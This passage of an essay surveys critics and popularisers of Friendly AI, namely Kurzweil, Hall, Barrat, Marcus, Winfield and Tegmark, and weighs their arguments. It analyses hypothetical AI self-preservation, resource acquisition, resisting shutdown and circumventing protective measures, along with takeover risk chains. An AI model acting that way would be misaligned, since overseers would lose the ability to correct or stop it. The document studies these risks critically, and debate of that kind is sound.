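In a short passage, Kurzweil wrote that Yudkowsky had extensively analysed designs and ethical rules that might help ensure that an AI able to modify itself "remains friendly to biological humanity and supportive of its values". Since nobody could recall such an AI, its makers would have to "get it right the first time", and its first design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". Kurzweil's notes cite *Creating Friendly AI* and the popular introduction, both from 2001, for these ideas.

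This is a good summary for its length, but the word "nonrecoverable" is important. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make moral mistakes and wanted an AI that could repair them. A reader who remembered only the first phrase would think he was asking for perfect programmers.

Kurzweil then dismissed the whole approach, writing that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one. He had recommended a technical barrier for nanotechnology, which was to build tiny machines that cannot copy themselves without codes sent from outside, but he thought an intelligent machine would easily overcome such a barrier.

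Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity is Near* that a greater intelligence would find a way around protective measures designed by a lesser one. Yudkowsky had used the same argument against restraints. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, answered that designers could make the greater intelligence "not want to circumvent protective measures", in which case the argument fails. He linked to his own work on the subject, but he and Yudkowsky agreed on this point.

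Kurzweil relied instead on an open market, in which customers would accept or reject each small advance, and on promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society. He expected AI to develop from many separate projects and to end up inside human bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He admitted that this was vague and far from foolproof.

The market would help if AI improved slowly and its faults showed early. Customers can reject a product that harms them, but they have no reason to reject a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. They also often buy things that harm other people. The claim that AI "will be us" depends on how researchers build it. If they copy the brain or add to it, the result may inherit human values, but Yudkowsky's seed AI need not resemble a brain.

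Hibbard asked which of "us" the machines would reflect, and expected them to reflect the wealthy and powerful first. He pointed out that humans also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody concludes that an open market should handle those. Kurzweil had just co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so he accepted secrecy for some dangerous knowledge. Hibbard also complained that the book's main section on dangers covers genetic engineering and nanobots in detail but leaves out AI.

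### Hall's virtuous machines

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, chapter 20 of his book *Beyond AI* (2007), Hall argued that machines will probably grow more moral as they grow more intelligent. The chapter never uses the term Friendly AI. Hall, who also wrote about nanotechnology, described the Singularity Institute as an outsider, calling it a "reasonably well-funded think tank". He advised the Lifeboat Foundation, another non-profit concerned with technological disasters.

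He began by warning, as Yudkowsky might have, that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and that somebody would almost certainly build one, probably within two decades. He used "conscience" to mean moral machinery in the design of the mind, together with an ethic learned from a culture. He expected armies and companies to build the first AIs, and an army does not want a machine that questions its orders.

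Hall was much less worried about how fast AI would improve. He estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers of the time could run a human-level AI. The first such machines would be "secretaries and truck drivers", and even an artificial computer scientist would add only one more researcher to the field. Progress would speed up noticeably only when the machines working on AI rivalled the whole human research community. He therefore expected about ten years to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and machines significantly more capable than people.

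Marvin Minsky thought that a mind might need far less computing power than the brain appears to use, in which case almost any business or university already had enough. Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to the truth than most researchers believed, which makes the ten years less certain than they sound.

Hall wrote in the chapter that "AIs stand a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are". His main argument was historical. Human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet people who once lived in small warring tribes now live fairly peacefully in societies that span continents. Hall credited better ideas, and concluded that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. Machines would start with those ideas and without the animal inheritance. They could remember what earlier machines had learned and inspect their own motives. They would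 also lack the instinct for rank that Hall blamed for the Milgram experiments, in which ordinary people were willing to torture a stranger because a scientist told them to. A machine that might live forever would also have more reason to be honest, because it would have longer to regret a dishonest deal.

Hall's evidence included World Bank figures from 2006, in which wealth in rich countries came to $439,063 per person and natural resources made up only 2 per cent of it. Most of the rest was people's skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concluded that lying, cheating and stealing benefit people only in the very short term, and that smarter people are more likely to understand this.

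The figures are good evidence that honest cooperation makes societies rich. They do not show that it pays an individual who is far stronger than everyone else, and Hall's other examples have the same gap. In one, you can make eight widgets an hour or four doohickeys, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets while Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you swap twelve widgets for all of his doohickeys. Making the same goods yourself would have taken

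52 ÷ 8 + 8 ÷ 4 = 8½ hours

so you have saved half an hour, and Joe has saved four. Hall concluded that machines will gain by trading with people however productive they become.

The calculation assumes that Joe keeps his workshop. If you could take it over and put a copy of yourself in it, the copy would make 32 doohickeys a day instead of Joe's eight. Software is easy to copy, as Hall says elsewhere in the chapter, so a machine could do this. The economic argument shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that had a better use for Joe's materials.

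Hall also asked readers to choose between a world where everyone has to be honest and one where anyone can cheat. Nearly everybody would choose the first, but the choice leaves out the possibility that only a superintelligence could cheat successfully. To show how crude human honesty is, he cited an experiment at Newcastle University in which a department's coffee fund collected nearly three times as much money when the price list had a picture of eyes on it instead of flowers. The experiment also suggests that honesty depends partly on feeling watched, which offers little reassurance about a machine that people can't supervise.

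Hall acknowledged the main difficulty under the heading "The Bad News", where he wrote that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. He also saw that any goal, even the good of humanity, gives a machine a reason to acquire resources for itself. He proposed starting machines off "nice" and choosing good traits that they would have no reason to remove as they improved themselves. His candidates included an understanding of economics and game theory, and the ability to prove oneself trustworthy.

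Like Hall, Yudkowsky was looking for something that would survive a machine's self-improvement. Hall's traits last because they are useful for almost any purpose, but that means they would also help a machine with a bad purpose, just as understanding economics helps a swindler. Yudkowsky wanted the purpose itself to last, because he did not expect intelligence to supply a good one. Philosophers were also debating whether intelligence leads to good purposes.

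Hall named Yudkowsky once in this argument, listing him with Steven Pinker and Jeff Hawkins among those who had suggested that AIs would lack the baser human instincts and "thus would not need moral restraints". Yudkowsky did suggest that AIs would lack those instincts, but the quoted phrase makes him sound unworried. He rejected restraints because he thought they would fail.

The two projects also have different aims. Hall wrote that if humans proved more selfish and dishonest than every other kind of mind, AIs might decline to have dealings with them, "and we would deserve it". He hoped that people would instead learn from the machines and improve. But a machine that refused to deal with people for sound moral reasons would still fit Hall's idea of success, while Yudkowsky would have to call it a failure, because a Friendly AI by definition benefits people.

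### Barrat and the race to be first

Barrat had made documentaries for about twenty years and held no post at the Institute. He told Science Book a Day (2013) that his interest in AI came to a head in 2000, when he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were "casually optimistic" about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. Clarke was more troubling. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, reported that the conversation with Clarke completely changed Barrat's views. John (2016), in *James Barrat’s “Our Final Invention”*, quoted the book's second page, where Barrat wrote that before this change he "had been drunk with AI's potential".

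For *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat also interviewed Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, whose paper Russell and Norvig had cited. The book's main technical argument, which comes from Omohundro, is that a machine pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and acquires more resources, so it has a reason to do both. Barrat wrote that without "meticulous, countervailing instructions", a self-improving machine "will go to lengths we'd deem ridiculous to fulfill its goals".

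He specified that the machine would also be "self-aware", which makes the danger sound needlessly like a film plot, because the argument would apply equally to a machine with no inner life. The phrase "countervailing instructions" suggests orders that hold the machine back from what it would otherwise do, the kind of restraint Yudkowsky rejected.

Barrat described coherent extrapolated volition as a component of Friendly AI that would let a machine anticipate what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He added that it should work democratically, so that a few people's norms did not rule everybody. Yudkowsky had proposed extrapolated volition as the machine's objective. Barrat's description conveys the idea to a general reader but presents it as an ability, and a machine could predict people's considered wishes perfectly and still ignore them.

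Barrat warned that Friendly AI as a whole was incomplete and optimistic, because nobody knew whether it could be expressed in mathematics. He doubted that it would be ready before companies or armies built a powerful machine without it. He feared that competition, which Kurzweil had expected to give AI good values, would leave no time for them. Danaylov called Barrat's book the most thoroughly researched reply to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that he had read.

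In *Is Skynet inevitable?*, Bailey wrote that Barrat considered hopes for a harmless AI like Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, "silly pipe dreams". Yudkowsky would have agreed if Barrat meant that a machine would not turn out like Samantha by luck, but not if he meant that nobody could build a benign machine on purpose. Barrat's doubts about timing support only the weaker claim that the attempt may come too late, which could equally be a reason to put more people to work on it.

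Barrat recommended that governments and companies cooperate. He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a meeting of AI researchers modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for gene splicing. Kurzweil had praised the same conference and wrote that nobody had reported an accident in thirty years. The biologists could name the kinds of experiment they wanted to ban, but AI researchers in 2013 had no agreed list of dangerous experiments. McGinnis had argued that nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would bring powerful AI closer.

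According to a guest review of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* on Scientific American's blog network, the book's argument had until then mostly been confined to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". The investor and blogger Peter (2014), who already knew the subject, was less impressed. In a review also titled *Our Final Invention*, he found that Barrat presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous way. He also thought Barrat showed too little curiosity about why so many supposed AI experts disagreed, and so would change few minds. Fear explains why some people stay silent about a danger, but Halevy, Allen and Hibbard had all given reasons for their views, and readers need such reasons to judge whether the alarm is justified.

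### Chess, spaceships and the speed of light

The psychologist Gary Marcus discussed Barrat's book in The New Yorker on 24 October 2013. His article, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?* (Marcus, 2013), raised the concern that powerful machines might fight people for resources. Marcus acknowledged that most people dismiss this fear as "silly science-fiction drivel" from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but he thought Barrat had made a strong case for being at least a little worried. He expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as the two decades Kurzweil predicted, but thought that a century later nobody would much care about the difference.

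He came close to the subject of Friendly AI, without mentioning it or Yudkowsky, when he wrote that "the real question is about values", specifically how to instil them in machines and how to negotiate with machines whose values differ from ours. The second question assumes that the machines will still have some reason to negotiate.

Marcus mainly objected to Omohundro's remark that a chess-playing robot might want to build a spaceship "if it is smart enough". He called it glib to presume that a robot smart enough to play chess would want such a thing, and observed that Deep Blue had never shown any interest in acquiring resources. But Omohundro meant a robot intelligent enough to see that a spaceship could help it win, and Deep Blue had no information about anything beyond the board. The example shows that skill at chess isn't enough to produce the behaviour, but Omohundro hadn't claimed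 that it was. The objection is useful because it leaves open how much a machine must understand before it becomes dangerous.

Marcus then warned against complacency, because machines' goals "could change as they get smarter". Omohundro described a different danger, in which the chess machine seeks the spaceship to further its original goal.

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, was more sceptical in an article for The Guardian in August 2014. He compared the difficulty of building human-level AI with that of travelling faster than light. He wrote that people should be "cautious and prepared" but "don't need to be obsessing" about superintelligence.

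Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel does not fit well, because known physics appears to forbid such travel, while human brains show that physics permits human-level intelligence. Winfield could reply that he was comparing the engineering, and that something possible can still be far beyond anyone's ability to build. Even so, AI researchers can study the brain as a working example, which would-be builders of a faster-than-light ship lack.

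Winfield's better argument is that the danger depends on several conditions all being met. Researchers would have to build a machine as intelligent as a human. The machine would then have to understand fully how it works, make itself superintelligent, and begin to consume resources, by accident or out of malice. Finally, people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield thought this made the danger improbable, though not impossible.

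Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is then

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

If each of the five steps in Winfield's chain has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The number of steps therefore matters less than how likely each one is. Friendly AI's supporters thought the last two were very likely once the third had happened, because almost any goal gives a machine a use for resources and a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off. They could also question the second step, since a machine might improve itself without fully understanding how it works. Even a 3 per cent chance of losing everyone would be high, so Winfield's chain is a much better argument for his advice not to obsess over the risk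 than for doing nothing about it.

### Tegmark's physical objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used Yudkowsky's term in his popular 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*, and again in a three-page paper of 4 September 2014, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge*. He helped to found the Future of Life Institute the same year, so he was not hostile to work on the problem. The paper shares its main title with Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter. Tegmark defined a Friendly AI as a superintelligent one "designed to safeguard humanity and its values". The paper cites only one text by Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, which was by then thirteen years old, but it also cites Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and Omohundro's paper.

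He began with what he called a cornerstone of the idea, that a machine will try to keep its present goals as it becomes more capable. He found this plausible at first, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But he doubted that the rule would hold, for several reasons.

People often change their goals as they grow up and learn, and Tegmark saw no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. A better understanding of the world might also show that a goal makes no sense. He imagined an AI told to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark thought the same could happen to a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human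 life.

This is a real gap, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom had listed a similar one among their open questions earlier that year. It is widest for a machine that has only the literal goal. Yudkowsky's 2001 design was meant to treat a goal as an estimate of what its programmers were trying to achieve, so that it could work out what they would want if they learned that souls did not exist. Nobody had built such a design, but the document Tegmark cited was largely about this kind of mistake.

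His other reason was that a machine which understood itself might subvert its goal, as people subvert the goal of their genes. Evolution shaped humans to have as many descendants as possible, yet they use contraceptives. Tegmark explained that working out which action leads to the most descendants would take far too much computing, so evolution gave people rough shortcuts, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food. People follow these desires, and contraceptives and diet drinks let them do so without serving the original purpose.

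By this account, however, people never had the genes' goal. They kept their own desires and ignored the purpose that had produced them. The analogy therefore shows that a process that selects for one goal can produce an agent with another, not that an agent will abandon what it wants. Designers who train a machine have reason to worry about that. Tegmark had found a way Friendly AI could fail, but the failure would happen while the machine was being made, before it had a friendly goal to subvert.

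The second half of the paper is more original. A chess program's goal is clear because the board and the rules limit it, but a superintelligence's goal would have to cover the whole future. In physics, everything is an arrangement of particles. Tegmark argued that, leaving quantum effects aside, a fully precise goal would have to state "how all particles in our Universe should be arranged at the end of time". But there may be no end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier would not usually last.

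He also considered a function that scores how good every arrangement is. There are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) possible arrangements. Most contain no stars, planets or people, so people cannot judge from experience how good they are. Words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" come from preferences that evolved in one species, and a superintelligence might be unable to define them rigorously.

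Some of these requirements go beyond what a goal needs. A goal can concern what happens along the way instead of a final state. The reward in Russell and Norvig's suffering example is a sum over the years, and it needs no final year because later years count for less. A function also does not have to list every arrangement, since a short rule can score any number of them, as a chess program scores positions it has never seen.

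Words such as "human" and "happy" still pose a problem. People use them successfully without defining them in terms of particles because they seldom meet cases where the meaning breaks down. A superintelligence searching for the highest score could create enormous numbers of such cases, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiling faces. Tegmark had come to this problem of categories through physics.

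He then looked for goals that physics could define. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, was one, but maximising it leads to a uniform universe in which nothing happens. He also listed these:

- the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria
- "causal entropy", a measure of how many future possibilities remain open
- the AI's ability to predict the future
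- the universe's capacity for computation
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, if one theory of how to measure it is right

None of the candidate final goals seemed right to Tegmark. Even consciousness fails as a goal, he argued, because ten billion people in unbearable pain might have more of it than nine billion happy ones. He concluded that nobody had yet found "any final goal for our Universe that appears both definable and desirable". In his view, humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physical problem, so a superintelligence with a precise physical goal could probably achieve it better without them.

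The first goal on his list is a partial exception, since a machine that turned as much matter as possible into human bodies would keep the species going. The result would still be a nightmare, which supports his broader point that a definable goal may not be desirable. He reaches the same conclusion in his general argument as in the Riemann Hypothesis example, and the general argument shows why choosing another physical quantity as the goal would rarely help.

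Tegmark wrote that "to program a friendly AI, we need to capture the meaning of life". Keiper and Schulman had made almost the same demand, saying that designers would have to solve all of ethics. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid that demand. Tegmark did not discuss it, but his objection partly applies to it, because programmers would still have to tell the machine which arrangements of particles count as people and which processes inside them count as wishes.
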